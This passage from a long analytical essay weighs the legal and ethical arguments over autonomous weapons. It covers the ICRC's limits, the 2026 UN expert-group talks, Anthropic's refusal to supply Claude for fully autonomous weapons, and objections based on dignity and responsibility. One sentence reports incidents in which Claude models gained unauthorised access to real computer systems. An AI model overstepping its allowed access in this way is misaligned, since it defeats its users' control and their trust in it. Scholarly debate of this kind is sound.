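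Suppose the robot's image software identifies an ambulance as a troop carrier with 97 per cent certainty. If the governor requires 95 per cent, it finds no violation and permits the strike. The governor can stop attacks that the robot's own information shows to be unlawful, which would rule out the revenge and deliberate cruelty that soldiers sometimes commit, but it can't correct that information. Raising the threshold would block more doubtful strikes, but it would not help when the software assigns high certainty to a wrong identification.

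Arkin accepted much of this. He proposed such robots for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and later supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard he had set. His design is best read as describing what a lawful machine would have to do, while leaving the hardest part, recognising the facts, for others to solve.

### Heller on real soldiers

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller objects that critics imagine an ideal soldier. He draws on decades of psychological research into how people make decisions and describes many distortions, including confirmation bias. People favour evidence for what they already believe, so a team that expects tanks at dawn will tend to see them. Fear, anger and physical limits make such errors worse, and training has had only modest success in reducing them.

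Heller adds that the law requires less understanding of other people's minds than critics suppose. A soldier may attack an enemy in uniform without asking what that enemy is thinking, so the task is to recognise the uniform. A wish to surrender protects a combatant only if he shows it clearly, for instance by laying down his weapon and raising his hands. Heller thinks a machine could learn to recognise these signs.

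An enemy may raise his hands to lure his opponents closer. Heller admits that there is no obvious way to compare how well humans and machines detect this trick, but he sees no reason to expect a large difference. He thinks a machine would almost certainly wait longer before firing, because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

Heller concedes more on some other tasks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are obviously toys, Heller expects a machine to recognise them at least as well as a person. If they look real and nothing the mother shouts reveals that the children are playing, he accepts that a human would be better at recognising it. He also accepts that in some environments machines will struggle to judge a strike's military advantage, and therefore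 its proportionality.

Given these concessions, Heller's argument is strongest where armies wear uniforms and the legality of an attack depends on what a sensor can detect, and weakest in a village where fighters dress like everybody else and the meaning of an action depends on who is doing it and why. In predicting that machines will overtake soldiers overall, he assumes that the human advantage in such cases will be small, or that human failings there will outweigh it.

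### The drone and the bomb

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians binds the people who attack, not their weapons. A bomb can't tell soldiers from civilians, but attackers can still meet the duty by choosing carefully where and when to use it. Wood gives this argument in reply to critics who say that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't make the distinction themselves.

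In the abstract, Wood also accuses critics of defining these weapons too broadly, but in the article he adopts the same broad definition and says that the critics share it. His better complaint is that they describe a machine that hunts people and then condemn a whole class of weapons, most of which target missiles, radars, ships and tanks.

He tests the legal point with an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside. Its military value is so great that the law would tolerate up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building and might damage the offices next door, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it will mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers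 for pistols.

Wood argues that using the drone violates distinction no more than using the bomb does, even though the drone singles out civilians and shoots them. The drone makes no choices in a legal sense and only executes a process. The attacker would direct either weapon at the same lawful target, the command centre, and expects fewer civilians to die if he uses the drone. Because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the attacker would be obliged to use the drone.

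The example is persuasive on its own terms, and it exposes a weakness in the claim that a weapon which sometimes selects civilians must always be unlawful. But it depends on the building being a military objective, which lets Wood treat the dead cleaner as incidental harm from an attack on the building. The commander at the river has no such building, and her marked area, which contains farms and a public road, is not a lawful target as a whole. She can therefore only be attacking whatever matches the target profile. If the weapon picks an ambulance there, the harm to the ambulance can't be called incidental to an attack on something else. On Sari's view that attackers must verify the actual vehicle, the law would also examine the selection itself.

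The argument also depends heavily on the alternative being a bomb. If a team of soldiers could raid the building and spare the cleaners at a risk the attacker could reasonably accept, the same duty to minimise harm would favour the soldiers. The figures are also Wood's assumptions, and a real commander would need evidence that the drone kills three to five civilians rather than all ten.

### The soldier as the standard

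Commanders don't control every shot their soldiers fire. They trust soldiers to make lawful choices out of their sight because an army has trained and assessed them first. In a 2016 chapter on "taking the man out of the loop", Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. He would allow the use of such a weapon only if it could comply with the law at least as well as a soldier. He focuses mainly on the period before armed forces receive the weapon, since a commander in the field has little chance to examine or correct its software. *Command Responsibility* (2021) also starts from the fact that commanders don't control every shot, and defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires.

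Corn's standard is attractive because it doesn't require perfection of machines when nobody requires it of people. But it doesn't specify which soldier the machine has to match, and the fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise have done the job. As Wood explains, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that a man is too badly wounded to fight and must spare him, while the pilot of a fast jet often can't see this and may lawfully attack. If an army replaced the infantryman with a drone that detects only as much as the pilot can see, the drone might meet the pilot's standard, yet more wounded men would die.

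Treating a machine like a recruit raises another problem. When a soldier passes a test in recognising enemy vehicles, his instructors can assume he knows a great deal that they never tested. He knows what a school bus is, for example, and that people in white coats beside a vehicle are probably not its crew. A machine with the same score may know none of this. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave outside the test, and developers would have to test directly for abilities that armies take for granted in people.

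### Schwarz and Renic's reply

Critics say that autonomous weapons weaken the link between what the operator intends and what the weapon destroys. Heller answers that this link has been weak for decades. The American Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, searches for any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War sat in deep water and released a torpedo at any submarine it identified by sound as Soviet. Infantry also fire into areas where they only suspect the enemy is. In each case, Heller says, people intend to attack a class of target or an area, and the weapon carries out that intention.

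Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that these are poor precedents because the weapons that worry critics most will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and will act with much more autonomy. The specific actions of these weapons will be harder to predict, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming such a system amounts to deciding, in the moment, to kill.

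The reply succeeds against some weapons. The crew that laid a CAPTOR mine could say what class of target they had chosen, and few civilian objects sound like a Soviet submarine. If a neural network has learned to pick out "hostile behaviour" from video, its operator can't state exactly what it will match, so it is hard to say she intended each result. But this difference comes from how broad and opaque the target profile is, not from autonomy alone. A weapon that uses a neural network only to recognise one type of warship, far out at sea, follows its operator's intent about as closely as the mine did. Schwarz and Renic have shown that Heller's precedents don't cover every autonomous weapon, but not that all such weapons break the link between intent and result.

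Schwarz and Renic's criticism of Heller's evidence is more damaging. Heller supports his optimism about recognising uniforms with a company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy. He cites another company's detector, which recognised certain weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty, as evidence that machines can tell real guns from toys. Schwarz and Renic point out that the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither system had to cope with smoke, camouflage or an enemy trying to fool it. Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of the mistake he finds in others, since he compares today's soldiers with a machine that might exist one day.

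Schwarz and Renic also cite Project Maven, a US targeting programme in which, by one account, people approved as many as 80 targets an hour. A human signed off each target, so Maven is better evidence about hurried people than about autonomous weapons, and Heller could cite it as easily as they do. Weak figures for machines also don't prove that soldiers do better. Schwarz and Renic themselves call it an open question how far better data and hardware will solve computer vision's problems.

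### Soldiers and machines on the same task

To close that question in the machine's favour, somebody would have to measure how often people and machines go wrong when they do the same job. One accuracy figure for each would not be enough. Suppose a weapon classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly, and strikes everyone it takes for a fighter. The result depends heavily on where it is:

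| | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters struck | Civilians struck | Share of strikes that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military column | 980 | 20 | 931 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Market town | 20 | 980 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

The machine is equally accurate in both places. A study would therefore have to report wrongful strikes and missed targets separately, for a realistic mix of people and objects. Counting only wrongful strikes would favour a weapon that never fires, and counting only targets destroyed would favour one that fires at everything.

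The people in the comparison also need to be tested under realistic conditions. Testing rested volunteers on photographs would make soldiers seem better than they are in battle, while forcing them to answer "shoot" or "don't shoot" would keep them from asking a question or walking around for another view. The machine should be tested on the difficulties it is likely to meet, including decoys and vehicles it never saw in training. If the real alternative is a remote pilot, the test should use one, since a remote pilot is also out of danger.

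Heller's figures come from commercial products, Wood's come from a hypothetical case, and Arkin's demonstration was run in simulation, so none of them can establish whether a machine carries out intent better than a person. A good result would also apply only to the task tested. If a machine beat tired soldiers at telling tanks from ambulances in open country, the commander at the river would have a strong reason to launch it, but that result would be no guide to whether she should send the same machine to look for fighters in the town behind her.

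## The argument that acceptance should depend on limits and proven reliability

Many governments and organisations would accept some autonomous weapons, but only if certain conditions hold before anyone switches one on. If a weapon has proved reliable only in open country, for example, a commander could use it only there. The ICRC's conditions are mostly limits on where, when and against what people use the weapon. The AI company Anthropic's condition is about the technology itself, which it considers too unreliable today but capable of improvement.

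### The ICRC's limits, applied at the river

The ICRC bases its limits on the commander's duty to be satisfied before launch that any strike the weapon could make would be lawful. If she fires a guided missile at one tank, she has one strike to assess. Broadening the loitering weapon's target profile, enlarging its area or letting it operate longer adds possible strikes, until nobody could assess them all. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits the type of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, keeps the weapons away from civilians, and requires effective human supervision.

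The limit on targets would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only because of their location, their use or what the enemy intends to do with them. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A tank almost always contributes to the enemy's fighting. The hotel becomes a civilian building again when the troops leave, but a sensor overhead may not detect the change. An attacker has to work out the enemy's plans to classify the bridge.

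The commander's profile of armoured vehicles would meet this limit, and few farm vehicles look like tanks. But the limit doesn't exclude an armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier's hull, or a burnt-out tank whose destruction would gain her nothing. The ICRC claims only that targets of this type carry a lower risk. She would still have to find out what else in the area shares the outline. If the enemy builds ambulances on that hull, she could narrow the profile to vehicles with a turret and a long gun. The weapon would then not attack troop carriers, which is a real loss, but she would know much better what could trigger it.

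Limits on area and time reduce the number of protected vehicles the weapon will meet, however good or bad its software is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a protected vehicle similar enough to a target to trigger a strike turns up on average once every five hours in each ten square kilometres of the district. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours would meet about ten of them. Cutting both the area and the time to a tenth, so that it searches ten square kilometres for half an hour, would reduce that number to a hundredth, or about one vehicle in every ten launches.

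The same cuts in area and time also make the weapon less likely to find the enemy. If the column arrives forty minutes late, a weapon set to run for half an hour will already have disarmed itself. A commander who knows where the column is can accept tight limits with little loss of effectiveness. One who has only a vague idea will want a larger area and more time, but she probably also knows less about who else is there. The limits therefore reduce the weapon's effectiveness most when the commander is least able to make the judgement that the law requires.

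Scale matters because fifty loitering weapons launched together can make fifty mistaken strikes. It also makes proportionality harder to judge, because states have long disagreed about whether to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. The ICRC treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that must comply with the law. A commander who launches fifty weapons against a division may instead want to count the advantage of stopping the whole division.

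The strictest limit would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. The harm a strike does depends on who is nearby, and the commander doesn't know where or when it will happen. She must also consider foreseeable indirect harm. If a burning tank blocks the only road to a hospital, patients may suffer long after the strike. Keeping the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects would remove most of these uncertainties.

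Her marked area contains farms and a public road, so on a strict reading she could not launch. She would have to mark a smaller, empty area, or get the farmers out and close the road. Armed forces already take such measures with some autonomous weapons, including putting up barriers to keep civilians out. Under this limit, they could still use the weapons over open sea, in deserts and along emptied stretches of a front, but it would rule out their use in nearly all fighting in towns.

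This could sometimes make things worse for civilians. A commander who may not launch the loitering weapon may still be allowed to shell the road if she doesn't expect excessive civilian harm. The shells might kill more farmers than a weapon that dives at one tank. The existing duty to choose the less harmful weapon would then favour the one that the new rule forbids. Wood's case of the drone and the bomb has the same structure.

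A fixed rule always forbids some uses that would have reduced harm. States that banned anti-personnel mines accepted that a mine might sometimes have done less harm than shellfire, because they preferred a rule that commanders under pressure couldn't argue their way around. Whether a similar rule for autonomous weapons is worthwhile depends on how often these weapons would do less harm than the alternatives when used among civilians. So far, the evidence that they would consists mostly of hypothetical cases.

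The remaining limit requires effective supervision. A person must be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, or the weapon must destroy or disable itself where necessary. The loitering weapon's one-hour timer meets only the requirement that it destroy or disable itself. If it also had a radio link and a camera, the operator could call off the dive when a tank crew climbs out with raised hands. The limit on target types would not protect that crew, because the tank beside them still matches the target profile.

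The ICRC's statement that "any and all possible strikes" must comply with the law seems to demand certainty. Elsewhere, the ICRC asks only that the weapon's user account for foreseeable changes and be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. A user who expects a protected vehicle to trigger the weapon in one launch out of ten plainly fails this test, while one who expects it in one launch out of a hundred thousand probably passes. The ICRC's position is therefore less strict than a demand for zero error, but it sets no threshold between these two rates, which makes it less precise than an engineer would like.

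### Weapons nobody can predict, and weapons aimed at people

Limits on area and time are of little use to a commander who doesn't know what will trigger her weapon. The ICRC would therefore ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that their users can't direct them at a specific military objective or can't limit their effects as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output its user can't understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. It is especially concerned about machine learning that keeps changing how a weapon functions after activation, because the weapon may then behave differently in an attack than it did in testing.

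How much this would ban depends on what "explain" means. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided bombs. Anyone who uses a GPS-guided bomb needs to know that it relies on GPS, because the enemy may be feeding it false signals, but doesn't need to understand every circuit. By the same standard, the commander using the weapon at the river would need to know what its sensors measure, what fits the profile, how darkness or rain affects it and how it reacts to decoys. A weapon with a fixed neural network and a long test record could meet that standard. If "explain" meant saying why the network matched a particular vehicle, few trained systems would pass.

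The ICRC objects to swarms because their users would have only probabilities to rely on. Artillery officers rely on probabilities too, so the objection must be that nobody knows the probabilities for a swarm in battle, or that the range of possible outcomes is too wide. Both concerns are reasonable, but people could investigate them for a given swarm before banning it.

The proposed ban on weapons that target people is based instead on how a person can change from a lawful target to a protected human being within seconds, and the change may depend on a motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look the same on camera whatever his motive. If he means to sell the weapons, the law still protects him from attack, but if he is helping the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he is doing so.

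Surrender has no single agreed sign either. Belgium and France regard a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle makes some of the same movements as one about to shoulder it. A wounded man may lie still, wave his arms in pain or stagger towards the enemy's lines for help.

Heller expects machines to learn the clearest of these signs, and he may be right. Even then, part of the ICRC's argument would stand, because it also concerns what the commander can know. When she launches a weapon against people, she can't tell who will trigger it or what that person will be doing then. She can at least expect a tank's legal category to stay the same for an hour. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

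The text the ICRC proposed to the expert group in August 2026 would ban weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. It would not ban a weapon that recognises tanks and kills the crews inside them. The ICRC bases this distinction partly on the precedent of landmines, where states banned the type that a person sets off. It also worries that police forces could acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons for use outside war, where human rights law generally allows force only as a last resort. The UN human rights office, according to Anews, fears that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain them too.

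The ICRC thinks a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed them. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers as earlier successes.

### What the expert group agreed

Many states favour a similar combination, which diplomats call the two-tier approach and which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN expert group in Geneva spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on "elements of an instrument", or material for possible future rules. The group works by consensus, so any of the weapons convention's 128 parties can block proposed wording.

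The draft that the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated in July 2026 contained most of what an advocate of proven reliability would want. Its paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four measures to implement them. Paragraphs 38 and 39 called for testing, including in realistic and variable conditions, and for weapons that identify, select and engage targets with adequate predictability and reliability. Paragraph 39(c) also required traceability and explainability.

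The ICRC called this draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But it wanted to add its proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons and to restore earlier versions' restriction to military objectives by nature.

The terms in paragraph 39 were already in dispute. Some delegations objected that humanitarian law doesn't use them and that states don't agree on what they mean. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation said that each term has a separate technical meaning. In its view, the system had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects within the law.

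On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revision that kept the paragraph and tried to clarify the terms. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, he also changed the text slightly so that it called only for people to be able to understand a weapon, because it is difficult to ensure that they do understand it.

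The chair removed another paragraph altogether, which dealt with manufacturing and related matters. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is the language of treaties. The chair thought replacing it with "should" could weaken states' existing obligations, so he left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

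Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that, after further deletions, the adopted report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that it had also lost references to design and development and one to ethical considerations. The organisation said that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts support its description. Austria told a later meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been lost. The chair's summary of the result also omits the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability".

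That summary appears in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which records a preparatory meeting held the following week. According to the chair, the adopted elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people should exercise them. They also contain measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

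This last requirement preserves much of what predictability meant, since a user who understands a weapon's effects in various conditions can largely foresee what it will do. It doesn't replace reliability, because a commander may understand her weapon and know that it picks the wrong vehicle one time in five. The general law would still forbid her to use it in many places, because she could not direct it properly at a military objective. But the states deleted the reference to reliability, which would have required developers to show how often the weapon picks the right target.

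Governments interpret even the agreed passages differently. On the last afternoon Türkiye stated, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon. It read paragraph 36(d) of the text then under discussion as allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. It also said each state would review the legality of new weapons under paragraph 37 according to its own obligations. The operator at the river authorised an area, a profile and an hour, so on Türkiye's reading her launch might satisfy the text without any of the ICRC's additional limits.

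### Two more years, and no decision on legal force

The elements then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Support for binding rules had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

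The conference needed consensus, so a majority was not enough. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules within a short timeframe. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended at about 4:45 on Saturday morning. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop".

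Under its new two-year mandate, the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto.

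Supporters of binding rules argue that the present law leaves too much to interpretation. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria said that without legal clarity, many different national approaches could undermine the law. It saw no point in further discussion of what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Supporters also fear that armies will buy weapons that hunt for trucks in towns while diplomats deliberate, and that their governments will then be reluctant to agree that such weapons were unlawful all along. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had jointly appealed for a treaty in August for similar reasons.

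Russia argued the opposing case in the United Nations transcript. It regards existing humanitarian law as fully applicable to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing argument for additional preventive bans or restrictions. It believes such weapons have great advantages and could reduce harm. It accepts human control as an important way to comply with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Türkiye also opposes treating the elements as a step towards a binding instrument. It wants to protect legitimate research and industry, and rules out any duty to share source code or training data.

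The opponents are right that the law already applies, and the ICRC agrees. But there is still no agreement about what the law requires of a loitering weapon over farmland. Russia's objection to preventive bans is harder to dismiss. A rule written before a weapon exists depends on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the rule may forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians. The ban on blinding lasers, which supporters cite as a precedent, is only partly comparable, since nobody claimed that blinding lasers would make war safer for civilians.

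Supporters also have a practical problem, because a treaty that the main producers refuse to join would bind mainly the states least likely to build these weapons. It might still influence the others through public pressure or the conditions that allies and suppliers set. The compromise kept those producers in the negotiations but left open whether the result will bind them.

### Anthropic says that today's AI is not ready

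Anthropic develops Claude, a large AI model that US defence and intelligence agencies use for tasks such as analysing intelligence, simulation and planning operations. In February 2026 the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and made clear that he did not object to the weapons in principle.

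Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He said fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, might also prove critical one day. But "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them, he said, and Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

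"Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and interpret images. The claim is about these models, so it has little bearing on a ship's gun that tracks missiles or a small program trained only to recognise tanks. A general model could help with some of the hard cases. For example, it may be able to recognise a stretcher and infer what it suggests about the people carrying it. But it can also behave in far more ways, so developers have more to check before they can say what it will do. According to the page that carries Amodei's statement, the company reported in July three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents bear on whether such a model stays within the limits its users intended, although none involved the use of weapons.

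Amodei's view carries authority because his company builds the product and sees it fail. He also had a commercial reason to keep selling it, which makes his refusal more credible. But his argument is incomplete because he gives no error rate, describes no test, and doesn't say what performance would be good enough. "Not yet" implies that some result would change the answer, but unless the company names that result, supporters and opponents can't tell when its condition has been met.

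### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

According to Amodei, Anthropic refused to remove the two safeguards after the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that removed them and accepted "any lawful use" of their models. By his account, officials had threatened to drop Anthropic from their systems if it kept the safeguards, and to label it a "supply chain risk", a label he said the government had never applied to an American company. They had also threatened to force the removal of the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

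The Pentagon has a serious case for its demand. In a democracy, the government, unlike a software company, answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it fights. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and a clause that rules out a whole class of weapon comes close to being one. If every supplier wrote its own exclusions, the rules of war would vary by contract, and a commander would have to know which company's software each system used before planning an operation.

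"Lawful" is also a real restriction. It excludes indiscriminate attacks and any weapon too erratic for its users to direct at a military objective. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires commanders and developers to minimise unintended engagements. If Amodei is right about today's models, many of the uses he fears would already be unlawful or contrary to policy, and his exclusion adds little. To add more, it would have to forbid uses that the law allows, and the Pentagon can reasonably ask why a vendor should decide that.

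An exclusion written into a contract could also remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. The armed forces might test a later model in secret, find it better than the soldiers it would replace, and still need the company's permission to use it. An army that plans around one model also can't risk the supplier withdrawing consent in the middle of a war. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treats the company as a security risk and the other treats its product as essential. This dependence makes them easier to reconcile, since a supplier who might withhold a product poses a greater risk the more essential the product is. That doesn't show that a label meant for adversaries was a fair response to a disagreement over contract terms.

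Anthropic can answer most of this without claiming authority over military policy. An aircraft engine maker will refuse to certify its engines for altitudes at which they tend to stall, and people don't see this as an attempt to control the air force. Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular military operation and that, to its knowledge, the two exclusions had not slowed the adoption of its models. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

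The appeal to law also has a gap. The Pentagon's directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, so "lawful" doesn't guarantee that the directive's safeguards will stay in place. Humanitarian law sets no minimum accuracy for target selection. The United States has said that a commander may rely on a weapon of "sufficient reliability", but it didn't say how reliable that is. Human Rights Watch names the United States among the states that pressed for changes to the expert group's text. A promise to do only what is lawful therefore doesn't settle how reliable a weapon must be, and Anthropic doubts that its models are reliable enough.

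A federal district court ruled on the dispute on 27 August, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. Lawsuits over how a government treats a supplier usually depend on the government's statutory powers, the procedure it followed and the supplier's rights. A judge can decide these questions for either side without finding out how often a model would choose the wrong target, so the company and the Pentagon would still need testing to establish that.

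### If the machines improve

Anthropic's condition and the ICRC's lead to different results if the technology gets much better. Suppose in ten years a weapon recognises surrender, wounds and civilian clothing more reliably than an infantryman, and independent tests confirm it. Anthropic's stated objection would mostly no longer apply, provided proper oversight existed. The ICRC would still want to ban the weapon's use against people, because it insists that a human must judge the status of the person attacked. The commander who launches the weapon would know that it rarely errs, but she still could not say who would trigger it or judge that person's status herself.

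Some of that opposition rests on the ICRC's empirical claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender, which good enough tests could refute. The rest depends on how to read the law. If Sari is right that someone *or something* may verify the target after launch, a very reliable machine could do part of the verification the law requires, and the commander would have to establish that it does so well. If the ICRC is right that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, using the weapon against people would remain unlawful even though better recognition would make it safer.

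## The argument that even perfect compliance would not be enough

Suppose engineers built a weapon that never struck anyone the law protects and never did anything its user hadn't intended. Some opponents would still refuse to use it against people, because their objections don't depend on the weapon making a mistake.

### A person should decide afresh

In May 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the best-known of these objections to the UN Human Rights Council and called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) reported his argument that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He added that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights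 expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

In a 2016 chapter that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that using force against a person is so grave that a human being must decide each time whether to do it, even if a machine would be more accurate. Letting a machine determine whether a person dies may amount to treating that person as an object. On this view, an enemy soldier who is a lawful target can still be wronged by how he is killed, because nobody who understands what death is has considered whether to kill him.

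Heyns thought other considerations mattered besides dignity. In his 2013 report, he accepted that if robots could comply with humanitarian law better than people, there could even be an obligation to use them.

### Missiles and mines don't understand killing either

Heller's basic answer, which he also gives about torpedoes and mines, is that the weapon only carries out a decision to kill. The people who launch it made that decision, and they know what death is even if the weapon doesn't.

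Heyns could reply that those people decided about a class of targets, not about the particular man who is killed. But Heller points out that much modern killing is just as impersonal. The crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet don't know the names or faces of the people below. In "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who the men were.

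These examples defeat the claim that whatever does the killing must understand it, but they are weaker against the demand for a fresh decision. The bomber crew may know nothing about the people at an airfield, but somebody chose to bomb that airfield that day. The drone crew saw a particular group of men and could have let them go. A commander who launches a weapon to search for people has not made that kind of choice about anyone in particular. Heyns's supporters could also accept the comparison with mines and conclude that mines triggered by a person's footstep were always wrong for the same reason.

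Some critics emphasise what victims feel. Heller replies that a person under fire usually can't tell whether a human or a machine chose the target, and might not prefer the human. He cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests it may be worse to be killed by someone who could take pity on you but won't. This is a good answer to a claim about fear, but Heyns's argument doesn't depend on the victim knowing how he was chosen. People can be wronged without knowing it, as when somebody secretly reads their letters.

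Other critics say that killing in war is honourable only if the killer risks his own life, or that it should weigh on his conscience. Heller's reply to them is more convincing. A rule that required risk would condemn sniping, high-altitude bombing and most other remote warfare, and an army that followed it would lose soldiers for no military purpose. He also doubts that many soldiers in a firefight think about the meaning of killing, and notes that whoever launches an autonomous weapon can feel the burden afterwards.

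Heller admits he can't refute someone who believes both that death by machine is dehumanising and that avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken killings. He doubts many people believe the second part. Even the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that these weapons are wrong in themselves, accepts that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants. An absolute ban on grounds of dignity would sometimes mean letting a frightened soldier shoot a civilian whom the machine would have spared. That civilian has dignity too, so people who favour such a ban have to explain why the way a lawful target is killed should matter more than the civilian's life.

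### Who answers for the deaths

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow raises a different objection. He asks who should answer for an atrocity by an autonomous weapon, such as an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The designers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong people, the commanding officer did not order it to, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that none of them can satisfactorily be held responsible. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be unethical.

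His condition covers every death in war, including the death of a lawful target, so it applies even to a weapon that makes no errors. But it is less persuasive in that case, because a commander whose weapon kills exactly the people she wanted dead seems as responsible as if she had ordered an artillery strike.

Sparrow's argument works only if the machine chooses independently enough that its commander isn't responsible for what it does, but not independently enough to be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects this argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Critics of Sparrow can argue that if the machine makes its own decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the people who built and used it are.

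The simplest alternative is to hold the person who activates the weapon responsible. The commander at the river chose the weapon, the target profile, the area and the hour. In Heller's account, she commits a war crime if she deliberately uses the weapon to attack civilians, or launches it knowing that it is virtually certain to attack them. Under customary law, launching it while aware of the risk may sometimes be enough.

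Others may be guilty even when the officer who launched the weapon is not. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer did not know that the weapon couldn't tell the difference, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding the crime.

If nobody could have foreseen the error, nobody is criminally responsible. Heller accepts this but says the same gap in responsibility already exists for human soldiers. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks the important question is whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

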